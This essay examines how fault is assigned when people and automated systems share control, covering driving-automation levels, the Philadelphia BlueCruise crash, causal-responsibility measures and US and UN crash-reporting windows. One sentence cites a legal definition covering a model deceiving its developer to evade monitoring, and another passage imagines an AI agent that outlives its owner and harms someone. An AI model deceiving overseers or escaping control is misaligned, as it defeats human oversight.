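# Attributing fault when people and automated systems share control

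## Shared control and the records made after an accident

In shared control, a person and an automated system both help to run something, such as a car, an aircraft or a program that acts on someone's behalf. Accidents under shared control often have causes on both sides. For example, a driver may be looking at a phone when the car's sensors miss a stopped vehicle, or a clerk may approve a payment that the software should never have proposed. Companies, accident investigators, database editors and courts record what happened, and other people later treat these records as evidence of who or what was at fault. But helping to cause an accident is not the same as being at fault for it. Fault requires a breach of a duty that helped to cause the harm, so a machine can be a cause of a death for which somebody else, or nobody, is at fault.

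### Three ways of sharing control

When people and machines share control on the road, the machine usually acts and a person supervises it. A car on a motorway keeps itself in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, while the driver watches. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the driver's part as "monitoring the environment, including detecting hazards and automation failures". Partly because drivers have almost nothing to do for most of a journey, they come to trust the machine beyond what it can do, and their monitoring lapses. Investigators call this overreliance.

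Control can also pass back and forth. With ordinary cruise control, the driver presses a button to have the car hold its speed, then takes back control of the accelerator by touching the brake. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is a handover, and a machine's signal that the person must resume control is a takeover request. A handover can also happen without a request or a button press. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which the NTSB found "overrode" the car's Autopilot system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

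Software more often works under a person's approval. An assistant program drafts a reply to a customer and an employee clicks "send". Or the person gives permission in advance, for instance by letting a travel program book any hotel under a certain price, and the software then acts alone within that limit. The person's part may take only a second, and it may come days before the harm. Anyone investigating such an accident needs to know what the software proposed, what the person saw and which permissions were in force. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) want operators of AI systems to preserve similar information: how users interacted with the system, what actions software agents took, how permissions changed, and which people had the power to approve or escalate.

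### Who must watch, and who must respond

Cars have the most settled vocabulary for how people and automated systems divide the work. It comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose scale of driving automation dates from 2014 and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself under all conditions). Most of the difficult accidents involve Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must watch the road and who must respond when something goes wrong. The descriptions below follow SAE International's public chart (2021).

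| Level | Who must watch the road? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, constantly | The driver, by steering, braking or accelerating as needed |
| 3 | The system, while it is on | The system, until it asks the driver to take over; then the driver |
| 4 | The system, within the conditions it can handle | The system; it will not require anyone to take over |

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch throughout. At Level 2 and below, the person is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The big change comes at Level 3, where the person is no longer driving, even in the driver's seat. US regulators call any system at Level 3 or higher an automated driving system (ADS). Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers the rule of thumb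 that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

Drivers do lose track of what these systems require of them. Ford's BlueCruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but it is still a Level 2 system because drivers must keep their eyes on the road. After one fatal crash, a BlueCruise driver told police that the car had been in "auto drive" mode.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels to features, so a car's level at any moment depends on which feature is on. The same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in its owner's street, so an accident record that gives only the make and model does not establish the level at the time of the accident. The taxonomy leaves hazard warnings off the scale because a warning does not change the driver's role. Knowing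 the level also does not establish whether the car had automatic emergency braking, or whether it was on. The NTSB found that a BlueCruise driver can switch emergency braking off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise.

Most importantly for questions of fault, a level assigns roles in advance. "Level 2" means that the driver was supposed to be watching. Somebody has to find out afterwards whether the car did enough to keep the driver watching, and whether an attentive person could have responded in time. The law also need not follow SAE's definition of driving, and Newly Possible cautions that "driving" may have a broader legal meaning.

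### Four kinds of record

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the aim is to give the agency timely notice of possible safety defects, which it can then investigate. Companies must file whether or not they have verified the information or agree with it, so a report is not an admission of fault or a finding of any kind.

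Similar reporting duties now exist for AI systems other than cars. The European Union's AI Act sets a ten-day deadline for reporting a serious incident in which someone has died, and California's law on the most advanced models sets a fifteen-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues note that the Californian definition includes some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

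The NTSB, which investigates independently and by law does not assign blame, looks for what it calls the probable cause of an accident, "with the intent of issuing safety recommendations to prevent similar crashes", as it wrote in an early notice on a crash in San Antonio. Its investigators can take the recording modules out of the wreck, laser-scan the vehicles, obtain phone records and toxicology results, and publish all of it, which hardly anyone else can do. This takes time, and the final report on San Antonio came out more than two years after the crash. The NTSB's independence also has a practical limit. Ford was a party to the San Antonio investigation, and the NTSB needed Ford's technicians to retrieve and decrypt some of the data. That is no reason to distrust the result, but the manufacturer determines much of what investigators can find by deciding what the car records.

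AI incident databases are newer, and their editors mostly work from other people's accounts. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's monitor takes its cases from news coverage, while the other two also accept submissions from the public. The databases are meant to help people see patterns across many systems and industries, and to put some pressure on companies that would rather not publish their failures.

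Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions that several databases use to decide which events to include. The AI Incident Database requires "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated", so its editors need to claim very little about cause. The OECD requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly. An accident can therefore enter the OECD's monitor only after a person or program has decided that the AI system was among its causes, and the causal statement in the entry serves to justify its inclusion.

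Courts write the last kind of record, and only when someone sues or prosecutes. A civil judgment settles who must pay and how much, while a criminal one settles whether a particular person committed a particular offence. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes a civil case over the death of Naibel Benavides Leon in a crash that involved Tesla's Autopilot. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and the judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jurors had to set the punitive damages high enough to punish, taking into account how much Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had. The size of the award therefore reflects Tesla's wealth as well as its conduct, and is not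 a sound basis for estimating how much of the crash the software caused.

### One crash, several accounts

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit the back of a Hyundai stopped in the left lane and pushed it into a Toyota stopped just ahead. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford was traveling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Its driver had last handed control to Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system about a minute and three-quarters before the impact, and the system was still on. Control had therefore changed shortly before the crash, even in this plain case of a driver supervising an automated system. Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

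Ford learned of the crash from the NTSB and then informed NHTSA, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2024) announced an investigation covering an estimated 130,050 cars, after that filing and another on the San Antonio crash allowed NHTSA to confirm that BlueCruise had been on. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely from a phone, that stemmed from overreliance on the system and misuse of it. It named Ford's design, which permitted excessive speed, as a contributing factor. By contrast, an AI-generated explanation in OECD's *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes* (2026) says that the system's failure to brake or steer "directly" led to the deaths. The fourth record is unfinished. Newsday reported that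 the driver faces a charge of homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date when the NTSB published its findings. Each of these records can be right, because NHTSA wanted to know whether there might be a defect to investigate, the NTSB what would prevent the next crash, the OECD whether the event belonged in its collection, and the prosecutors whether a person had committed a crime.

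The defence lawyer in the criminal case told Insurance Journal that Pennsylvania law requires the intoxication to have caused the deaths, so a failure of the driving system might defeat the charge even if the driver was drunk. This was a first reaction, as he had not yet seen the complaint and knew of no state case law on the point. His argument would make a shared cause an all-or-nothing matter, whereas the NTSB ranks the causes.

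The OECD entry attributes the deaths to the system's "use and malfunction", and the word "malfunction" is harder to defend because it normally means that something did not work as its makers intended. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, a design Ford chose to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. At 72 mph the cruise control was, in this respect, working as Ford intended. The OECD entry also covers Philadelphia and San Antonio with one causal sentence, whereas the NTSB listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor in San Antonio but not in Philadelphia.

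Even the car's own data need interpretation. The driver-monitoring module in the Philadelphia car rated the driver attentive, with high confidence, throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A still image from the same camera shows her facing forward and holding a dark object in front of her. The NTSB concluded that the monitor could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to something held up in the driver's line of sight. The log was correct about the direction of her gaze, but someone who relied on it alone would have misunderstood the crash.

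It is hard to record the cause of a crash when neither the driver nor the system had sole control. Naming only the driver in the Philadelphia crash would be accurate but incomplete, and would give Ford's engineers nothing to fix. Naming only the system would leave out a driver whom the NTSB found impaired and who was going about 27 mph over the limit. Percentages like those the Tesla jury assigned account for both, but the jurors had no way to measure a two-thirds share of a crash. A list of everything without which the collision would not have happened would include even the two cars standing in the left lane.

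## Cause, contributing factor, fault and blame

By the but-for test, an event is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in civil injury cases. Every accident has many but-for causes, most of them innocent, like the stopped cars in Philadelphia, so anyone writing a useful record has to choose among them. Writers usually label the ones they choose "cause", "contributing factor", "fault" or "blame", and readers easily mistake one label for another.

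### Two supervisors

The most careful definitions of a cause and a contributing factor come from Annex 13, the standard for aviation accident investigations issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), reprints them. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to" the accident. Contributing factors are those that, if absent, "would have reduced the probability" of the accident or made its consequences less severe. Contributing factors are easier to show. An investigator can call high speed a contributing factor by showing only that a slower car would have been less likely to crash or would have hit less hard, but to call it a but-for cause, the investigator must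 maintain that the slower car would not have crashed.

Fault, unlike a cause or a contributing factor, requires the breach of a duty. Blame is the judgement other people then pass, and it usually also depends on what the person knew, intended and could have done.

Suppose an automated car fails to brake for a stopped lorry. In one version, the car gives no warning, and the person in the driver's seat has time to brake but doesn't. In the other, the car sounds an alarm several seconds ahead, but the person is looking at a phone and doesn't brake. In both versions, the person's failure to brake is a but-for cause of the crash, since braking would have prevented it. Their duties may differ, though, depending on the level of the system under SAE International's division of roles. A Level 2 driver must watch the road whether or not an alarm sounds, so the unwarned driver has probably breached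 a duty too, unless an attentive driver would also have missed the lorry. In a Level 3 car, the person may stop watching until the car requests a takeover, so the unwarned person has breached no duty.

A phone user in a Level 2 or Level 3 car is at fault if the alarm left enough time to respond. If a Level 3 car issues a takeover request one second before impact, using the phone may still be a but-for cause, because someone who had been watching the road might have braked. But the user had no duty to put the phone down until the request came. A Level 2 driver who is on the phone when a lorry pulls out too close for anyone to stop has breached a duty but has not caused the crash.

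Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the warning much more weight. They consider software that decides cases when it is confident and flags the rest for a human reviewer. If the software gets an unflagged case wrong, they hold the software and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible, even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake. If the software flags a case and the reviewer gets it wrong, they hold the reviewer responsible. This approach suits jobs in which people see only the flagged cases, but it suits Level 2 driving badly, because the driver is supposed to catch whatever the system has not flagged. It also seems harsh on the reviewer, because they class flagged errors as "inevitable", meaning that a human working alone would have made them too.

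### Both needed, or either enough

The supervisors' crashes each required two failures to coincide, but some other crashes do not. In case A, a Level 2 car approaches a stopped lorry and hits it because both the system and the driver fail to brake. If either had braked, the crash would not have happened. In case B, the system steers towards a barrier at the same moment that the driver misreads the lane markings and turns the wheel the same way. Either error alone would have put the car into the barrier.

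In case A both errors pass the but-for test. In case B neither does, because either error alone would have been enough to make the car hit the barrier. So by this test neither error was a cause of the crash, even though both occurred. Halpern illustrates the problem with a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, either of which would have started it.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* avoids this by letting the analyst change other facts before testing whether the outcome depends on an event. The event counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it after some set of changes, subject to conditions that rule out spurious causes. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on it. In their main example, an election, if a candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote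 is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

In case A the crash already depends on each error, so k is 0 and the system and the driver each get 1. In case B the crash depends on the system's error only once the driver's has been corrected, so k is 1 and the system gets 1/2. The driver gets 1/2 by the same reasoning. The two degrees in case A add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of a whole. A degree of 1 means that correcting that error alone would have prevented the crash.

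People who want shares often turn to the Shapley value, which economists first designed for dividing a surplus among the producers who had created it together, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide a group's blame among its members, and show that no other method satisfies a certain set of desirable properties. The method adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that each makes on joining. Write v = 1 for a crash and v = 0 for no crash, S for the system's error and D for the driver's. The system's share is then

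½ [v(S) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(S and D) − v(D)].

The driver's share is ½ in both cases. It is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) in case A and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) in case B.

| | Case A: both errors needed | Case B: either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A record that gives 50% to the driver and 50% to the system therefore hides whether the failures were jointly necessary or separately sufficient. Anyone trying to prevent the next crash needs to know which. In case A, either better automatic braking or a more attentive driver would have prevented the crash. In case B, correcting only one error would not have. The percentages that juries assign hide the same distinction, however carefully jurors choose them. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*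 (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility allows comparison between cases, while a Shapley-type value measures each party only against the others in the same case.

Shapley shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides up the events. Suppose that in case A the system failed to brake because of two faults, one in the camera and one in the radar, either of which alone would have disabled the braking. If the analyst lists the faults separately, there are three events and six orders in which to add them. The driver's error completes the crash in four of the six, so the driver's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though the driver did nothing different, and each sensor fault gets 1/6. The degree of responsibility is less sensitive to this division, since the driver still gets 1 and each sensor fault gets 1/2. But Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives,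 including one that halves the degree with every extra change.

These calculations cannot replace missing facts about timing. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people would say that only Suzy broke it. A model can produce that result only if it distinguishes whose rock hit. If the driver in case B turned the wheel half a second before the system did, the driver may likewise be the only cause. To find out, an investigator needs a control timeline, a time-stamped record of who or what was commanding the car at each moment.

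### Omissions and the norms behind them

Another difficulty is that both errors in case A are omissions. If the passenger beside the driver had pulled the handbrake in time, there might have been no crash, so the but-for test makes the passenger's inaction look as much like a cause as the driver's. Halpern gives the similar example of a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom should have treated a patient but forgot. The other 99 did not treat the patient either, yet nobody would list them as causes of the illness.

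Halpern's solution is to rank situations by how normal they are and look for causes mainly among departures from the normal. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and leave other doctors' patients alone, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. Similarly, a driver's failure to monitor the road can be a cause only if the driver was supposed to monitor it. A person in a Level 3 car may also not be monitoring the road before any takeover request, but they are allowed not to at that point.

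Halpern mentions legislation, the terms of a contract, and the conduct of a "reasonable person" as legal sources for such norms. A seat belt that falls short of the legal standard can be a cause of a death, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme forces, people would blame the circumstances of the accident. For automated systems, the owner's manual and the design add further norms, and these norms can conflict. In Philadelphia, the driver was supposed to watch the road, but the car's monitor classified her as attentive. Ford's cruise control ignored the stopped car by design, though most buyers would say it had failed.

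Under supervised automation, what people usually do can conflict with what they are supposed to do. Halpern notes that psychologists count frequency, moral judgement and agreed convention among the things that make an event seem normal. If most drivers' attention lapses after an hour of uneventful driving, then by frequency the lapse is normal and the system's failure is the departure that needs explaining, but by the manual the lapse is the departure. Overreliance makes this situation common, and two honest investigators could name different causes from the same log. Halpern accepts that normality gives the analyst enough freedom to make almost any causal claim come out false. If the analyst records where the norm came from, readers can at least dispute the choice.

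Norms also affect whether a later act displaces an earlier one as a cause. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob drops a cigarette in it, the law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire when Bob was careless, but not when he acted maliciously. By analogy, a designer's carelessness would remain a cause of a crash if the driver was merely inattentive, but might not if the driver deliberately defeated the monitoring system. Most misuse falls between these two cases.

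### What the person knew

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Their example is a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

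On Chockler and Halpern's measure, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing of a fatal side effect has a degree of blame of 0 if judged by what the doctor believed. A lawyer would reply that the doctor should have known, and by that standard the degree of blame is high. The same question arises for a driver who believes the car will stop for anything, and whether the driver should have known better depends partly on what the maker told buyers. Oddly, the measure gives a tiny degree of blame for one glance at a phone, because judged beforehand it is very unlikely to kill anyone, though a court would easily find a breach of duty. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, both of which matter for moral blame.

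Legal approaches tend to set conditions instead of calculating degrees. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes one model based on culpability and one on negligence. Culpability requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the relevant facts. Negligence requires that the person caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. A driver absorbed in a phone who never noticed the lorry lacks the knowledge needed for culpability but can easily be negligent.

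### Investigations that do not apportion blame

Safety investigators are not supposed to judge blame or liability. Under clause 3.1 of Annex 13, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate from the investigation. American practice is similar for both road and air accidents. The NTSB's rules of procedure (2022) describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings that do not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame".

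The U.S. Code forbids the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over the accident. The NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) distinguishes the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. A jury can therefore see the speed data and the measurements of the wreck without learning what the NTSB concluded from them. NTSB staff may testify in such cases about facts they gathered first-hand but may not give expert opinions. The statute covers civil actions for damages and leaves open how a criminal court might use a report.

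The NTSB's stated reasons are that Congress wanted to keep it out of lawsuits and that its reports should not unduly influence them. People also speak more freely to investigators who are not trying to blame them. Fairness is another reason, because an investigation without opposing parties gives the people it names fewer chances to answer than a trial would.

IFALPA objects that naming causes apportions blame anyway. Reports can run to hundreds of pages, and journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes". The public then concludes that a few avoidable errors by particular people explain the accident. IFALPA wants investigators to write only of contributing factors. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators never used "causes" or have stopped. IFALPA represents pilots, who have an obvious interest here, and it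 offers no evidence that people blame pilots less in those countries. Still, the objection has force, especially where investigators rank causes as the NTSB does. In case A the driver's failure and the system's failure have the same causal status. An investigator who calls one the probable cause and the other a contributing factor must have used some further standard, such as whose job it was to prevent the crash, and that is close to a judgement of fault.

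The drawback of IFALPA's remedy is that if everything is a contributing factor, readers can no longer tell which changes would have prevented the accident and which would only have made it less likely. The definition is also awkward in case B. Before the event, each error raised the probability of a crash, but since both happened, removing only one would have made no difference.

In practice, safety investigations are often not kept separate from legal proceedings. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason final air accident reports are late. Some countries suspend the safety investigation or restrict its access to evidence until prosecutors have finished. In March 2026 ICAO approved changes to Annex 13, effective November 2028, to make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay.

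### When nobody seems to be at fault

So far there has always been someone who might have breached a duty. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be no such person when a machine can learn. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour through learning, neither can predict it, so on this view it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms under the traditional concepts.

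The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest if responsibility requires predicting the particular act, but negligence requires less. A company that sells a driving system can foresee that the system will sometimes miss stopped vehicles and that some drivers will not be watching, without foreseeing any particular crash. Most supervised driving therefore falls outside the gap, as does any failure that follows from a known design choice.

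The gap is more serious for software that nobody owns or whose makers nobody can trace. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms someone. They draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They propose that the law could similarly give some AI agents a limited legal status, so that a court could seize an agent's money or shut down its software. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent is conscious.

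This reply is serious because it shows that victims can have a remedy even if nobody deserves blame, but it fills only part of the gap that Matthias described. Selling a ship pays the victims and gives owners a reason to take care, but nobody thinks the ship did wrong. The remedy also works only if the agent has something worth seizing. An owner who can be found might even prefer to leave victims to sue an agent with an empty account, so a court should still look first for a person or company that breached a duty.

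## When an automated system counts as engaged

To decide whether a driver or a manufacturer breached a duty, one must first find out who or what was controlling the car. Checking whether the system was on at the moment of impact is a poor test, because a driver who sees a crash coming may brake at the last moment, and braking takes control away from the system. For example, a car can drive itself towards a stopped lorry for half a minute and still be under the driver's control when it hits.

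The test can also overstate the system's role. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the European Union applies to Level 2 systems, allows a system to stay active while the driver overrides it with the accelerator, so the system can be on when only the driver is deciding the speed. A system can also be on but irrelevant to a crash, as when someone runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light.

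### Sixteen crashes and a last second

The best-known evidence on late disengagement comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The agency opened it in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, covering an estimated 830,000 cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

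The drivers had longer than that to react. In the crashes where NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all eleven cars had detected hands on the wheel.

Fortune (2022) correctly reported the one-second figure as an average. Futurism applied it to each of the sixteen crashes and treated it as a reason to doubt crash reports that had seemed to clear Autopilot. That doubt is partly justified, since "Autopilot was off at impact" can be true even if Autopilot drove the car until the last second. But the figure is not evidence that the software switches itself off to escape blame, because NHTSA did not explain what ended Autopilot's control in each crash, and a driver could have ended it by braking in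 the last second.

The investigation later expanded well beyond those sixteen crashes. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall covering every model with any version of Autopilot, accepting that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use during or just before the crash. In 211 of them, 13 of which were fatal, the front of the Tesla hit something or someone in its path. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where NHTSA could determine the timing. In 82% of the 135 incidents where it could trace the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design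 had not done enough to keep drivers engaged. It based this on how long the hazards had been visible and how late the drivers reacted, so it didn't need to settle whether Autopilot was still on at impact.

### Thirty seconds or five

To learn of crashes in which an automated system switches off shortly before impact, a regulator has to count the system as engaged for some time after it switches off. The Standing General Order does this with its 30-second rule, which predates the one-second figure (NHTSA, 2021).

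The current definition is in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued on 24 April 2025. A crash falls within the order if the ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. "Engaged" also includes any attempt to switch a system on during that period, even if the attempt was "rejected, aborted, or underway". NHTSA added the wording on attempts in April 2023, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

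A Level 2 car's crash inside the window is reportable only if someone is killed or sent to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist is struck. The company must also have heard about the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out to NHTSA that Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post.

UN Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the car of a serious collision if the system was on at the time or had been on within the previous five seconds. A collision counts as serious if someone needed medical help or if an airbag or similar device went off.

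At 70 mph a car travels about 940 m in 30 seconds and about 156 m in five. Braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, it takes about 98 m and a little over six seconds to stop. If a driver notices a stopped lorry 110 m ahead and brakes slightly less firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, the car hits the lorry at about 22 mph, 5.3 seconds after the driver takes over. If braking switches the system off completely, the crash falls outside the five-second window, even though the system drove the car to within 110 m of the lorry.

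The UN rule counts a system as "on" whenever someone has asked it for assistance, even if it is in stand-by and not controlling anything. Some cars may go into stand-by when the driver brakes, in which case the system is still "on" at impact and the five-second limit does not apply. So although the UN rule has a much shorter window than the American one, in some cars it may cover crashes long after the system stopped steering.

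In May 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, asked NHTSA to adopt the five-second window, arguing that this would fit the administration's wish to harmonise car standards with other countries. It also wanted NHTSA to stop requiring Level 2 reports altogether, mainly because of the burden. A manufacturer has to review every crash it hears about to see whether it is reportable, and by the 2025 model year roughly half of new vehicles offered a hands-on Level 2 system.

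NHTSA declined both requests later that month. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it defends the 30-second window as allowing for "the handoff time between manual and automated control" and for possible mode confusion, in which an operator believes the automation is doing one thing when its active mode makes it do another. Changing the window would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones. But NHTSA invited more research and will reconsider the question when it turns the order into a permanent regulation.

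The Alliance's case for five seconds seems weak. The burden it describes comes mostly from reviewing crashes, and companies would still have to check each crash to see whether the system had been on in the five seconds before it. The Alliance also wanted the shorter window for ADS crashes, but Regulation 171 covers only Level 2 systems, so it sets no precedent for ADS.

NHTSA has published little evidence for a 30-second window in particular, and the sixteen Autopilot crashes provide none. If the average gap between disengagement and impact was under one second, the sixteen gaps total less than sixteen seconds, so at most three could have lasted five seconds or more. A five-second window would therefore have caught at least thirteen of the crashes.

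In another group of 55 crashes in the 2024 review, the driver seems to have turned the wheel enough to switch off Autopilot's steering without meaning to or noticing, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane. NHTSA found that 43 of these crashes happened less than five seconds after the override. A five-second window that counted only full Level 2 operation could therefore miss up to 12 of the 55. The UN rule would probably catch them, because it counts a system as on if any of its features is on. The Alliance asked for the UN rule's window but did not mention the rule's definition of "on".

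### Four crashes under both rules

Suppose each of the following crashes sends someone to hospital and the company hears about it promptly. The first three involve cars with Level 2 systems, and the fourth involves a driverless car with an ADS.

| What happened | On at impact? | Must the company report it under the US order? | Must it notify under UN Regulation 171? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes one second before hitting a lorry | Not controlling speed | Yes | Yes |
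| The driver switches the system off 20 seconds before the crash | No | Yes | No |
| The driver tries to switch the system on ten seconds before the crash, and the car refuses | Not controlling anything | Yes | Yes if the system goes into stand-by, no if it stays off |
| A remote driver takes over a stopped car and hits a cyclist | No | Only if the ADS was on, or someone tried to switch it on, in the last 30 seconds | No |

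The system controlled the car until it was about 31 m from the lorry, which at 70 mph is one second before impact. Even hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would take only about 18 mph off the speed in that time. Someone who knows only that the system was off at impact may wrongly think that the driver drove into the lorry unaided. If they know only that the system was "engaged", they may wrongly assume that the driver never reacted.

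A driver who takes control 20 seconds before a crash travels more than 600 m in that time at a steady 70 mph. The system may have steered into a closed lane and left the driver struggling to get out of it, or the driver may have been driving well until a deer ran out. The American record will include both crashes, and a reader could wrongly suppose that the system was driving at impact. Under the UN rule, the company need not notify anyone of either crash, so someone who relies on the notifications could wrongly conclude that nothing goes wrong after a takeover.

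"Engaged" is especially misleading when the car does not let the driver switch the system on, because the system never controlled the car. Under Regulation 171, for example, the system cannot become active unless the driver's seat belt is fastened. Suppose an unbelted driver presses the button, misses the message on the dashboard and lets go of the wheel. A reader of the American data might blame the system's steering, when the better questions are whether the message was clear and whether the driver should have checked it. Such crashes are worth collecting because they raise these questions, and a test of whether the system was on would leave them out.

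In the remote-driving case, whether the company must report the crash depends on how long the car stood still. Under the order, it must file a report if the remote driver connects, looks around and hits the cyclist 25 seconds after the ADS gave up control, but not if the same sequence takes 40 seconds. A reader could wrongly blame the software for the reported crash and never learn of the other. The order's definition of "engaged" does not mention remote drivers, so it is unclear whether an ADS counts as engaged if it still watches for obstacles while a person steers. Regulation 171 does not apply, because it covers only systems that assist a driver in the driver's seat.

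### Inclusion without a finding of cause

Both windows determine which crashes a regulator hears about, not whether the system caused them. A system may be a but-for cause of a crash even if it switched off 40 seconds earlier, for example because it had taken the wrong exit. It may also have been on throughout and had nothing to do with the crash.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged Autopilot use. It set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault, and 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or Autopilot was not fully engaged. It could not reach a conclusion about another 131. NHTSA therefore did not count almost two-fifths of the crashes as evidence of how Autopilot performs.

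The American crash-reporting process moves too quickly to establish causes. Companies have five days to report a serious crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) estimates that a company needs about two hours to prepare a report and that agency staff can review most reports in about 15 minutes. NHTSA calls its reporting order "an early-warning mechanism".

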